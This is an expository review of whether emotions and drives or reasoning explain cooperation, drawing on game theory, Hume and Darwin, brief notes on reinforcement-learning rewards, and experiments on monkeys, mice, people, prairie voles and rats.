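# Emotion, drives and cooperation in animals and artificial agents

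## What drives, emotions and reasoning could each contribute to cooperation

Cooperation is behaviour by which individuals benefit one another, often at some immediate disadvantage to the one who acts. It occurs in mammals, birds and fish, among both relatives and unrelated animals. There are two broad, competing explanations of why an animal cooperates. The first is that it is motivated by emotional states tied to its needs, such as liking certain companions and becoming upset when they are gone. The second is that it understands what others want and are likely to do, and works out that helping them will benefit it. The question also matters to engineers who want an artificial agent to be well disposed towards people, because the agent may need only a better understanding of people or may have to have something closer to a need for them.

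### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation needs explaining because an individual who takes help and gives none often does better than one who gives. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, model this problem with a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects (withholds help) without knowing what the other will do. This table shows the points for the player whose choice is on the left.

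| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who both see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described much the same trap with two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs help with his harvest. Neither feels any kindness for the other or counts on the other's gratitude. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

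Repetition changes the sum. Let *w* be the chance, after any round, that the two players will meet again. The expected number of further rounds is then *w* + *w*² + *w*³ and so on, which adds up to *w*/(1 − *w*). Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. Defecting now gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation pays when the expected loss is larger than the gain:

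2*w*/(1 − *w*) > 2, which means *w* > 1/2.

When *w* is exactly one half, the two policies tie, with an expected total of 6 points each. The threshold depends on how the partner responds to defection. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that copies the other player's last move, punishes a single defection for only one round, so a player can exploit it by defecting once and then returning to cooperation. That player gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so steady cooperation is better only if 3*w* > 2, or *w* > 2/3.

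A high chance of meeting again makes cooperation possible but does not start it. Always defecting is also stable for both players, because the first to cooperate earns 0 while the other earns 5. Players must also be able to tell cheats from cooperators. Massen, Behrens and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative approach to affect and cooperation*, trace this condition to Robert Trivers, the biologist who worked out the theory of returned favours in 1971.

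### Why cooperation evolved and what moves the animal

An evolutionary biologist reads the points in the table as surviving offspring, while a psychologist reads them as whatever the animal values at the moment it acts. Biologists call the first kind of explanation ultimate and the second proximate. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, defines an ultimate cause as the benefit that probably led natural selection to favour a behaviour. A proximate cause is the situation that triggers the behaviour, together with the psychological or bodily mechanism behind it.

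An animal's motive for a behavior can be completely different from the reason the behavior evolved. A honeybee that stings an intruder dies defending the hive, which biologists call altruism, but she is more likely motivated by aggression than by kindness. Sex evolved because it produces young, but as far as anyone knows, animals are unaware of the connection, so they must have sex for other reasons. De Waal argues that, likewise, a benefit an animal cannot foresee cannot be its motive for helping, however large a part that benefit played in evolution.

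A biologist can therefore answer the first question without answering the second. For example, in a group where *w* is 0.8 and animals that return help leave more young than those that do not, the members might follow a fixed rule, grow fond of whoever helped them, or keep track of favours given and received. If the behaviour is the same, natural selection does not favour one of these mechanisms over another. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary and criticise writers on cooperation for confusing them. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, finds that some of these writers write as if the theory of returned favours implied a selfish, calculating motive, although Trivers himself suggested moral anger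 at cheats as a mechanism.

Not everyone is satisfied with such a clean division between immediate mechanisms and evolutionary functions. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made it famous in 1961. Fifty years later, in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) found that it was still widely accepted but central to several ongoing disputes, including the one over cooperation. Immediate mechanisms can plausibly influence evolution too. For instance, a taste for company might keep animals together long enough for them to benefit from repeated interactions. That is a good reason to study both mechanisms and functions, but we still can't infer a motive from an evolutionary function, and the emotional and intellect-based explanations disagree about the motive.

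### Needs, drives and emotions

A need is a condition, such as food, warmth or company, that an animal must keep within limits to function well. A drive is an internal signal that grows as a need goes unmet and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. The set point is the level that the drive acts to restore, and homeostasis is the process of keeping internal variables near their set points.

Hunger shows how a drive works. As the body uses up its stored fuel, the empty stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin and the shrinking fat tissue releases less of the hormone leptin. Both changes act on the brain and increase hunger. The animal looks for food and eats, the signals fade, and it stops. This account is slightly simplified, since animals also get hungry at their usual mealtimes, before their stores have run low, but the basic loop of deficit, signal, action and relief is sound.

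An emotion is a coordinated state of body and brain that changes what an animal attends to, values and does. When an animal is afraid, its heart speeds up, it looks for a way out, and it loses interest in food. The word "emotion" here does not imply conscious feeling. Massen and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the bodily and behavioural components of an animal's emotion without assuming anything in advance about its experience. Drives and emotions overlap, since a starving animal is also in a coordinated state of this kind. But a drive rises and falls with a deficit, whereas a companion's scream can set off an emotion in an animal that lacks nothing.

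In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin argued that pleasure in society and discomfort at separation probably evolved to induce animals to live together, just as hunger and the pleasure of eating evolved to induce them to eat. He also thought that hunger passes quickly and is only faintly remembered after eating, while the social instinct is always present. The analogy cannot establish that company has a set point. Testing that would require depriving animals of company by measured amounts and seeing whether they seek it more as the deficit grows.

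Attachment is narrower than a need for company because it is a lasting tie to a particular individual. An attached animal seeks to be close to that individual, is distressed when they are separated and calms down when they reunite. Darwin describes a dog that rests for hours in a room where everyone ignores it, but howls when left alone. This is not enough to show attachment, because he adds that any member of the family will do as company.

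Trust is accepting a risk that depends on another's behaviour. The farmer who labours first would be trusting the other, whether out of warmth or after carefully estimating the odds. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) notes that researchers often also require the act to be voluntary and intentional. The looser definition has the advantage of describing the act without assuming anything about its motive. Cognitive empathy is knowing what state another is in, and affective empathy is having one's own state changed by it. A skilled swindler may have a lot of cognitive empathy but very little affective empathy.

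### Reward in learning machines

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, receives information about its situation, picks an action, and then gets a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that lead to higher total reward more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward. For a cleaning robot, a designer might choose +1 for each patch of dirt it removes and −5 for each collision. Without the collision penalty, the robot may learn to run into furniture if that is quicker.

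Most such agents learn to increase a discounted total of rewards, in which a reward one step away counts for a fraction γ of its value, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, γ enters the calculation in the same way as *w*. However well an agent understands the game, if its γ is below one half it gains nothing by cooperating with the unforgiving partner.

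None of this requires the agent to have a need, feel anything, or even represent the reward. A reward function can refer to the score in a video game. It starts to resemble a drive when the reward depends on how far an internal variable is from its set point, so that docking at the charger brings a large reward when the battery is flat and none when it is full.

### The emotional account

The emotional account holds that emotional states are the main causes of cooperation and that reasoning is secondary. This view goes back philosophically to Hume's argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume observes that a merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. He learns the sum from the arithmetic, but his desire to pay doesn't come from it. Knowledge of causes and effects likewise cannot matter to anyone "if both the causes and effects be indifferent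 to us". Hume concludes that reason is "the slave of the passions", and that what people call a fight between reason and passion is really a fight between two passions, one of them calm.

This shows that some motive must come from outside reasoning, but not that the motive is social, because greed would serve Hume's argument as well as kindness. Darwin held that social instincts lead an animal to enjoy its fellows' company, feel some sympathy with them and help them. In a private notebook that the Darwin Correspondence Project reproduces, he described these instincts as feelings of love and sympathy "without regarding their origin", so he was addressing the proximate question.

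Darwin also disagreed with Adam Smith about sympathy. Smith had argued that the sight of another's suffering revives memories of one's own, and that people help in order to get rid of the painful memory. Darwin replied that any sufferer should then arouse as much sympathy as another, but that sympathy depends on existing ties and is far stronger for a loved one than for a stranger.

The best modern argument for the account starts from the delay between helping and being repaid. An altruist gives something up at once, while the return comes late or never, which makes altruism hard to learn. De Waal concludes that most animals cannot connect a favour with its eventual repayment. Empathy could move them to help on the spot, because it gives the helper an emotional stake in how the other fares.

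We can use the prisoner's dilemma to estimate roughly how large the stake would have to be. Suppose a player values its partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. Facing a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3*a* from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so cooperation wins if *a* is above 2/3. Facing a defector, it gets 5*a* from cooperating and 1 + *a* from defecting, so cooperation wins if *a* is above 1/4. A player with *a* above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, even in a single round and with no thought of the future. But if the points in the original table stand for offspring, a player who cooperates with a cheat because it cares this much still gets 0, so such caring could last only if it were mostly directed at relatives and at partners who give something back.

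There is a difficulty about what exactly the stake is. In experiments of the 1960s that de Waal describes, monkeys refused to pull a chain that delivered food when the same pull gave a companion an electric shock. They may have been concerned for the companion, or they may simply have found its reactions unpleasant and wanted them to stop. Psychologists call the second state personal distress, and an animal in it could do equally well by leaving. The psychologist Daniel Batson, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), claims more than distress for people: empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other's welfare. ("Ultimate" here means the final aim in the person's mind and has nothing to do with evolution.)

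### The intellect-based account

A defender of the intellect-based account can accept Hume's point that a cooperator must want something. On this account, ordinary wants, such as those for food, safety or a mate, are enough, without any special fondness for others. Understanding others' goals, reasoning about consequences, or keeping count of favours turns these wants into cooperation.

In 1937, the psychologist Meredith Crawford showed how far drives and reasoning might go toward producing cooperation. He gave two young chimpanzees a tray of food too heavy for either to pull in alone, with two ropes attached. To cooperate on this task, an ape needs only to want the food and understand that it needs a partner. Understanding also directs help to the animal that needs it, which shared feeling cannot do alone. When a punished infant rhesus monkey keeps screaming, other infants embrace it, mount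 it or pile on top of it. They have caught its distress, but on de Waal's reading they are trying to relieve their own. People also trade and keep contracts with strangers, and Hume himself, in *Of the obligation of promises*, traced promising to human convention rather than to natural feeling.

The reasoning account is weakest on animals. Massen and colleagues find a good deal of evidence that social mammals exchange services over long periods, but little that they actively keep track of these exchanges. They also report that tolerance and the quality of a relationship limit success even in tasks like Crawford's. Some facts also count against the emotional account. Darwin admitted that animals will drive out a wounded companion or gore it to death. He also doubted that every instinct depends on feeling. A caged squirrel pats down nuts it cannot eat as if to bury them, and he thought neither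 pleasure nor pain explained this.

### Emotion for the goal, understanding for the means

The two accounts are easy to combine, and their founders more or less did so. Hume wrote that an impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it", so emotion may set the goal while understanding finds the means. Darwin's theory of conscience is similar, since he expected any animal with strong social instincts to acquire a moral sense once its intellect came near the human level. Massen and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which people drew more on areas linked to emotion with familiar partners, and more on areas for inferring others' mental states with unfamiliar ones. Even the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, lists sympathy, resentment and guilt among the features that distinguish human cooperation.

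Agreement that drives, emotions and reasoning combine can obscure the remaining disagreements. If every motive counts as an emotion, the emotional account of cooperation is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Hume came close to such a broad definition with his calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which people know more by their effects than by any feeling. An emotion as defined above must be a measurable state that someone could in principle look for and find absent.

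The key question is then whether the other individual is part of the animal's goal or only a means to it. A hungry animal that understands its partner will cooperate for as long as cooperation brings food, but an animal that needs the partner's company, or whose own state worsens when the partner's does, has a reason to continue when the food stops. While cooperation still brings food, the two animals ordinarily behave alike.

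### Four questions and three kinds of experiment

Peony, an old chimpanzee living near Atlanta, had arthritis so bad that on some days she could hardly climb, and de Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, reports that other females helped her. Four questions would sort out a case like this:

1. Which need is involved? It might be the helpers' need for company, or for calm in the group, or none.
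2. Which state moves the behaviour, and can anyone measure it apart from the helping itself?
3. What happens to the behaviour when that state is removed and everything else stays in place?
4. Would understanding alone have been enough?

Watching animals cooperate does not show why they do it, and counting helpful acts in a laboratory shows little more. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2014) gives several possible explanations for its own results: apes that benefit others may be trying to get something back, avoid a quarrel or impress potential mates, or may just be repeating what earlier training rewarded. Some apparent help is not aimed at anyone. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) let one group of chimpanzees release a box of food to a partner, while for another group the same action kept the partner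 from getting food. The chimpanzees took part regardless of the effect on the partner, so the first group would have looked generous if the second had not been tested.

Drug experiments address the third question directly. If a drug that dampens distress also reduces helping, distress probably contributed. But such drugs can also make an animal sleepy, inattentive or indifferent to everything, so the result means little unless the treated animal still performs an equally demanding task for food. Lesion experiments, which destroy or disable part of the brain, can show that the part is necessary, but they are even harder to interpret, because one region usually serves several functions and the rest of the brain may adapt to the loss. If the behaviour survives the damage, the animal may simply have another way to produce it. The most convincing evidence comes from two treatments, one that abolishes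 helping but spares understanding and another that does the reverse.

Information-only experiments take the opposite approach to the fourth question. The experimenter gives a subject the relevant facts, for instance that a partner is in need or that a favour will be returned, and tries not to arouse the emotional state. If the subject does not help, the facts were insufficient in that setting. If it does help, the result is harder to interpret, because news of a partner's trouble can itself arouse concern. In Hume's example, his longing for a fruit ceased as soon as someone convinced him that it tasted bad, so the information changed his behaviour, but only through a desire he already had. The experimenter therefore has to measure the subject's emotional state as well as whether it helps.

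Artificial agents avoid part of this problem. A programmer can let an agent see its partner's condition but delete the one term in the reward function that ties that condition to the agent's own, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. No drug or lesion is that selective. However, the result applies only to that program and doesn't show whether animals work the same way.

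## Attachment in infant monkeys, isolated mice and paired voles

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought that an infant loves its mother because she feeds it. They counted only a few drives as basic, mainly hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex. They thought the infant learns to value its mother's face and touch because these come just before the milk, much as a dog learns to get excited at the sound of its dish. They called this kind of affection a derived drive. If they were right, an infant has no separate need for its mother's company.

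The American psychologist Harry Harlow doubted this. In *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), he pointed out that such learned values fade quickly once the food stops coming, whereas affection for a mother lasts for life. To test the theory, he needed infants that could move towards what they wanted. Newborn humans cannot do this, but rhesus monkeys can within days of birth.

### Wire and cloth mothers

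Harlow's laboratory took more than 60 infant monkeys from their mothers 6 to 12 hours after birth and raised them on bottles. The infants clung to the gauze diapers on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff replaced the diapers. Infants on a bare wire floor had trouble surviving their first five days. They did better with a wire cone in the cage, and better still when the cone had a cloth cover.

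Harlow then built two kinds of artificial mother. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, with a light bulb behind it for warmth. The other was bare wire mesh, also heated, and just as able to support an infant and hold a bottle. Eight newborns each had one of each kind in cubicles attached to the cage. For four infants, only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four, only the wire mother did. Equipment recorded how long each infant spent on each mother over 165 days. If affection derives from food, the infants that fed from the wire mother should have come to prefer it.

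Both groups greatly preferred the cloth mother. According to a secondary account, Early Years TV's *Harry Harlow's Monkey Experiments*, they spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and about one hour on the wire one. As they grew older, the infants that fed from the wire mother went to her less and to the cloth mother more, the opposite of what the derived-drive theory predicts. The cloth mother did not provide better nutrition. When Harlow raised one group with only a wire mother and another with only a cloth one, both groups drank the same amount of milk and gained the same weight.

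Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) describes frightening the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. The infants still overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

Harlow also put four of the infants in an unfamiliar room, six feet long, wide and high, for three minutes at a time. When the cloth mother was there, they rushed to her and clung. After a few sessions they began to leave her, handle the toys, and come back. When she was absent, they often froze, crouched, rocked and screamed, and their total distress score was about twice as high as when she was present. The infants clutched a cloth diaper that lay in the room at every session, but it never calmed them, and neither did the wire mother. Four other infants, raised without any artificial mother, were slightly more upset with the cloth mother in the room than without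 her.

These results show that a soft object calms an infant only if the infant also knows it. The infants sought the cloth mother, were distressed without her and calmed down when they had her back, so they were attached to her in the full sense of the word, even though she was inanimate. The attachment came from a need for contact and safety. Harlow also called feeding a variable of "negligible importance", which is too strong a claim to base on eight monkeys and one comparison. His later work qualified it, because infants given two cloth mothers, only one of which had milk, preferred the one with milk for roughly their first three months.

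### What the experiments cost the monkeys

Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave them artificial mothers, which he joked were better than real ones. He removed the artificial mothers from the first four infants at about five and a half months and brought them back only for tests. Monkeys raised without real mothers or companions often grew into adults that rocked, bit themselves and could not mate normally. Many of the females that did give birth ignored their infants or attacked them. In later experiments Harlow kept some infants in complete isolation for up to a year.

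According to Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment*, the damage was permanent only in monkeys separated for more than 90 days, and those moved to a normal social setting earlier largely recovered. The cloth mother could calm an infant but was not enough for it to develop normally. Contact is therefore only part of what an infant monkey needs from others, even if its absence upsets the infant most in the short run.

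### Bowlby's control system

In *Attachment* (1969), the first volume of his *Attachment and Loss*, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby modelled attachment on control systems such as thermostats. A control system compares a measurement with a target, which Bowlby called the set goal, and acts to reduce the difference. For a young child, the measurement is how near and how available the mother is.

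Suppose a child is content in a quiet park as long as his mother is within 10 metres. He is playing 6 metres away, so the attachment system is inactive and he is free to explore. A large dog barks. Alarm tightens the set goal to arm's length, so his mother is now too far away even though she has not moved. The child looks for her, calls and runs, changing direction if she walks towards him. When he reaches her, he clings, calms down and stops calling. When the dog leaves, the set goal returns to 10 metres and he goes back to his game. Tiredness, illness, pain and the mother's leaving also tighten the set goal. The sight of her may be enough to calm him after a mild alarm, but after a serious one he needs to be held.

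Bowlby offered this as an alternative to Sigmund Freud's view of motivation, in which psychic energy builds up until behaviour discharges it. If the urge to cling built up this way, it would grow with the time since the child last clung, even with his mother beside him, and an hour of crying alone would drain it. On Bowlby's model, a child can play near his mother all afternoon without building up any urge to cling, and crying in an empty room doesn't reduce the urge, because his mother is no nearer. When she picks him up, he can stop crying almost at once.

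Harlow's monkeys fit Bowlby's model in some respects. In one test, Harlow covered the cloth mother with a clear plastic box. The infants were upset at first, but they soon used the box as a base for play and were nearly as calm as when they could touch her. But after months of separation, infants reunited with the cloth mother clung to her for nearly all of the three-minute test and ignored the toys. An infant that responded only to its distance from the mother would have let go soon after contact. Bowlby's model can accommodate this if separation keeps the set goal very close to the mother for a long time, but then the length of past deprivation matters, as it does in hunger.

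### Whether company is a regulated need

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, put Darwin's comparison of company with food to the test in mice. They separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, and then measured how much they interacted during a ten-minute reunion. (They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate.)

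Mice from all six strains interacted more after isolation, and the longer they had been alone, the more they interacted. In the most sensitive strain, this effect was already growing within the first 12 hours. It levelled off after five days, and one hour together satisfied the need that five days alone had produced. The isolated mice were no more anxious than others and investigated objects no more than usual, so isolation had not simply made them restless.

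The same group then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus. This is part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger, thirst and sleep. One set of neurons was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet as soon as her sister returned, and became active again when the experimenters removed the sister. The more active these "isolation neurons" were, the more contact the mouse sought at reunion. Another set, the "reunion neurons", showed the opposite pattern.

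Activity that accompanies isolation need not cause anything, so Liu and colleagues made the neurons sensitive to light and switched them on and off:

| Change to the neurons | Effect on the mice |
|---|---|
| Isolation neurons on, mice living in a group | More social contact; mice avoided the place where the light came on |
| Isolation neurons off, mice kept alone | Less contact at reunion |
| Reunion neurons on, mice living in a group | No change in social contact |
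| Reunion neurons on, mice kept alone | Less contact at reunion; mice preferred the place where the light came on |
| Reunion neurons off, mice kept alone | No increase in contact |

The isolation experiments come about as close as animal research can to removing a state while leaving everything else unchanged. Isolated mice sought less company when their isolation neurons were switched off, and mice that already had company behaved as if they had been deprived of it when the neurons were switched on. Longer stimulation beforehand led to more contact afterwards. The reunion results are less clear. Switching off the reunion neurons did not prolong a mouse's interest in company, although it should have if those neurons alone satisfied the need. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the neurons or that other mechanisms also satisfy the need. Most of these experiments used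 between six and eleven mice.

Touch is the main thing that satisfies a lonely mouse. Sisters separated by a perforated divider for three days could hear and smell each other, but afterwards they sought as much contact as mice kept entirely alone. In a test that followed Harlow's work, isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. They sought less contact at the next reunion, while mice that ran through a bare tunnel did not. In the mice with neural recordings, the cloth tunnel reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons. But mice of a second strain, which reacts less to isolation, showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to them.

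The mouse evidence leaves unclear how loneliness relates to hunger. Liu and colleagues' isolated mice lost weight, and stimulating the connection from the isolation neurons to an area that controls appetite made mice eat less. But *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that briefly isolated mice ate more, and that those that ate the most also showed the strongest preference for company.

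### Craving company in people

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) asked whether people respond similarly. Forty healthy adults with active social lives each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they fasted for the same ten hours. After each session they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers.

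Thirty-six of the 40 felt lonelier at the end of the isolation day than at the start. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting, and the craving for company varied more from person to person. In another experiment, reported in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, the desire for company rose steadily by about 2.3 points an hour. Fasting had almost twice as large an effect on the desire for food as isolation had on the desire for company.

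The brain results are weaker than the title suggests. Tomova and colleagues predicted that social pictures would produce a stronger response after isolation than after fasting in a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, which are involved in wanting things. They found no significant difference in the anatomically defined area, but they did find one in a smaller set of points chosen for responding to reward and novelty. Even there, the response to social pictures was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The response rose with the craving people reported before the scan (a correlation of 0.36), but not with the craving reported during it (0.05).

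The researchers also trained a program to tell from hungry people's brain activity whether they were looking at pictures of food or flowers, then tested it on social pictures and flowers. It was right 54.2% of the time after isolation and 53.4% of the time on an ordinary day, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten hours alone makes most people want company, but these scans are weak evidence that the brain responds to this want as it does to hunger.

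The comparison with hunger also weakens over longer periods. The participants who were already lonely before the experiment craved company less after isolation. A review of animal work, *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, distinguishes isolation of under a week, which can make animals more sociable, from isolation of over two weeks, whose harmful effects grow with time. If the craving for company weakens after long deprivation, it may not lead a lonely individual to seek company again. The case for regulation is therefore good for mice over hours and days, reasonable for people over a single day, and doubtful for either over months.

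### Partner preference in prairie voles

Attachment would require a mouse to need one particular sister, which the experiments on isolated mice did not show. Prairie voles, small rodents of the North American grasslands, allow a stricter test because they are among the roughly 4% of mammal species in which mates form lasting pairs. Both vole parents care for the young.

Researchers measure the bond between paired voles with a partner-preference test. They house a male and a female together, often for a few days. They then tether the test vole's partner at one end of an enclosure and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other, and let the test vole roam between them, typically for three hours. If it spends much more time huddling with its partner than with the stranger, it has a partner preference.

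But huddling is only part of a bond. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* includes aggression towards strangers and strong distress at separation in its definition of a pair bond, and the standard test measures neither. Huddling also does not show how hard a vole will work to reach its companion, so Beery, Lopez and colleagues (2021) measured effort as well in *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*. Female prairie voles worked harder to reach familiar animals than unfamiliar ones.

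### Oxytocin and vasopressin

Oxytocin, a small hormone made in the hypothalamus, is best known for triggering the release of milk during nursing. Vasopressin is chemically similar. Both act by attaching to receptors, molecules on a cell's surface that particular hormones can activate. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, describes experiments in which female prairie voles given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a partner over a stranger, unless they also received a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor called V1a before mating could prevent both the preference for the partner and the aggression towards strangers.

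Male meadow voles mate with many females and normally show no preference for a partner. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and their colleagues used a virus to add copies of the prairie vole's V1a receptor gene to a reward area near the front of male meadow voles' brains. Prairie voles have many of these receptors in that area. The treated males then huddled with their partners much more than with strangers, while untreated males did not.

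Female meadow voles live in groups and form selective ties with one another, and Beery and colleagues found that they, too, work harder to reach familiar animals. The species can therefore recognise individuals and value some above others without the virus. The added receptor probably connected mating to abilities that the males already had, so journalists were probably wrong to conclude that one gene turns a promiscuous male into a faithful one.

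### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested whether oxytocin is necessary for a pair bond. They used gene editing to breed three separate lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each of these voles with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days and then ran the partner-preference test.

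In all three lines, both males and females preferred their partners, and they huddled with them about as much as normal voles did. Most also attacked strangers more than partners, although the males of one line did not do so reliably. Parents without the receptor cared for their pups, and some mothers nursed them successfully, though fewer of their pups survived to weaning and the survivors weighed less. These results are much harder to dismiss than a single odd result because three laboratories took part and each of the larger comparisons included two to three dozen males and about 20 females.

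There are two main ways to reconcile this with the drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors, in which case oxytocin was only partly responsible for the effects credited to it. Or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop a substitute. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of compensation, such as extra oxytocin or vasopressin, and found none, but they could not rule out subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act through the V1a receptor, so each receptor may compensate for the loss of the other. Removing the oxytocin receptor from adult voles, or breeding voles without either receptor, would help decide between these possibilities.

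Later work found that the missing receptor does matter if the voles are tested early enough. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* reports that normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor had no preference at those points, but females had one after a day and males after a week. Even then, they were friendlier than normal voles towards an unfamiliar member of the opposite sex when their partner was away. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* called the evidence solid but wanted larger samples.

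Friendship depends more heavily on the receptor. Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship* explains that prairie voles also form ties with others of their own sex, usually within a day or two. In 2025 a group that included Annaliese Beery studied these ties in females without the receptor. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships* reports that these females struggled to make friends, were not particularly motivated to be with a friend rather than a stranger, and quickly lost track of their friends in a group. Beery concludes that oxytocin is needed for specific relationships rather than for sociability in general.

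These findings contradict the claim that one hormone makes a bond, at least between mates. Oxytocin speeds up the formation of a pair and makes voles choosier, and it is more important for friends than for mates, perhaps because mating involves other chemical signals. Its popular image as a cuddle hormone is also misleading, because in Liu and colleagues' mice it contributed to missing company while the animals were alone. Oxytocin neurons were active during isolation, and blocking the hormone's receptor at that time reduced the contact the mice later sought.

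### What understanding could explain

Understanding plays some part in all these cases. An infant monkey has to recognise its cloth mother, and Harlow's infants still responded to theirs six months after he took the mothers away. A vole has to tell its partner from a stranger. This complicates the friendship results, because a vole that loses track of a friend in a crowd may have stopped caring about her or may be unable to recognise her. Researchers could find out which by checking whether the vole can still tell friend from stranger when the right choice earns food.

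Understanding does much less to explain why the animals want to be close at all. The infants that fed from the wire mother knew where the milk was, because they went there to drink, but they then went back to the cloth mother. Tomova and colleagues' volunteers knew they were safe and could see their friends again after the experiment, which may have kept their loneliness mild but did not prevent it. The clearest case is the mice living in groups, which sought more contact when a light switched on their isolation neurons, though nothing about their companions had changed and they had no new facts to reason from.

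A defender of the intellect-based account can accept all this and still argue that wanting someone near differs from wanting to help them. The cloth mother had no needs, so an infant that clung to the cloth all day was looking after only itself.

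## Rats that free trapped companions

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) tested whether rats would learn, without any training or food reward, to free another rat shut in a tube it could not leave by itself.

Experimenters locked one rat in a clear plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate run free around it. The two could see, smell and touch each other through holes in the tube, and the free rat could open the door by pushing hard enough to tip it over. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. In trial runs, some rats that failed to open the door in the first few days had stopped trying, so the experimenters opened it halfway after a set time. They counted only the times a rat opened the door before then.

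After about a week, 23 of the 30 free rats had learned to open the door, and by the last days they were regularly opening it within minutes. At first they froze when the door fell over, but in the second week they no longer did, probably because they expected it to fall. Few rats learned without a trapped companion: 2 of 20 with an empty tube, 1 of 8 with a toy rat in the tube, and 2 of 12 with an empty tube and a free companion behind a perforated screen. The last group shows that a companion close by but out of reach is not enough to make most rats open a door.

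### The chocolate test

Nine other rats each had two tubes to open, one holding a cagemate and one holding five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both equally quickly. Rats given a chocolate tube and an empty tube opened the one with chocolate much sooner. The rats with a trapped cagemate ate 3.5 of the five chips on average and the cagemate ate the rest, while those without one ate 4.8.

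Later writers have overstated how selfless the rats were. The review *Why help others?* claims that most of the rats freed the cagemate before getting the food, but the 2011 experiment found no difference in how long they took to open the two doors. It also did not show that the free rats left chocolate chips for their companions on purpose, since the companions may have reached some of the chips first. The rats had time to open both doors, and the results suggest that they valued freeing a companion about as much as getting chocolate.

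### Calming the free rat

Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested whether a free rat must be upset before it will help. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, they injected some free rats before each session with midazolam, which doctors use to calm anxious patients. Other rats got salt water, to allow for the stress of the injection, or nadolol, which blocks some of adrenaline's effects on the body but does not enter the brain. The table shows how many times the average rat opened the door in 12 days.

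| Injection | Trapped cagemate (16 rats per group) | Chocolate (8 rats per group) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | – |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | – |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The high dose of midazolam nearly eliminated helping. Rats on the same dose still learned to open the door for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or confused to work it. Nadolol made no difference, so the free rat does not seem to need a racing heart to help, and midazolam probably worked through the brain.

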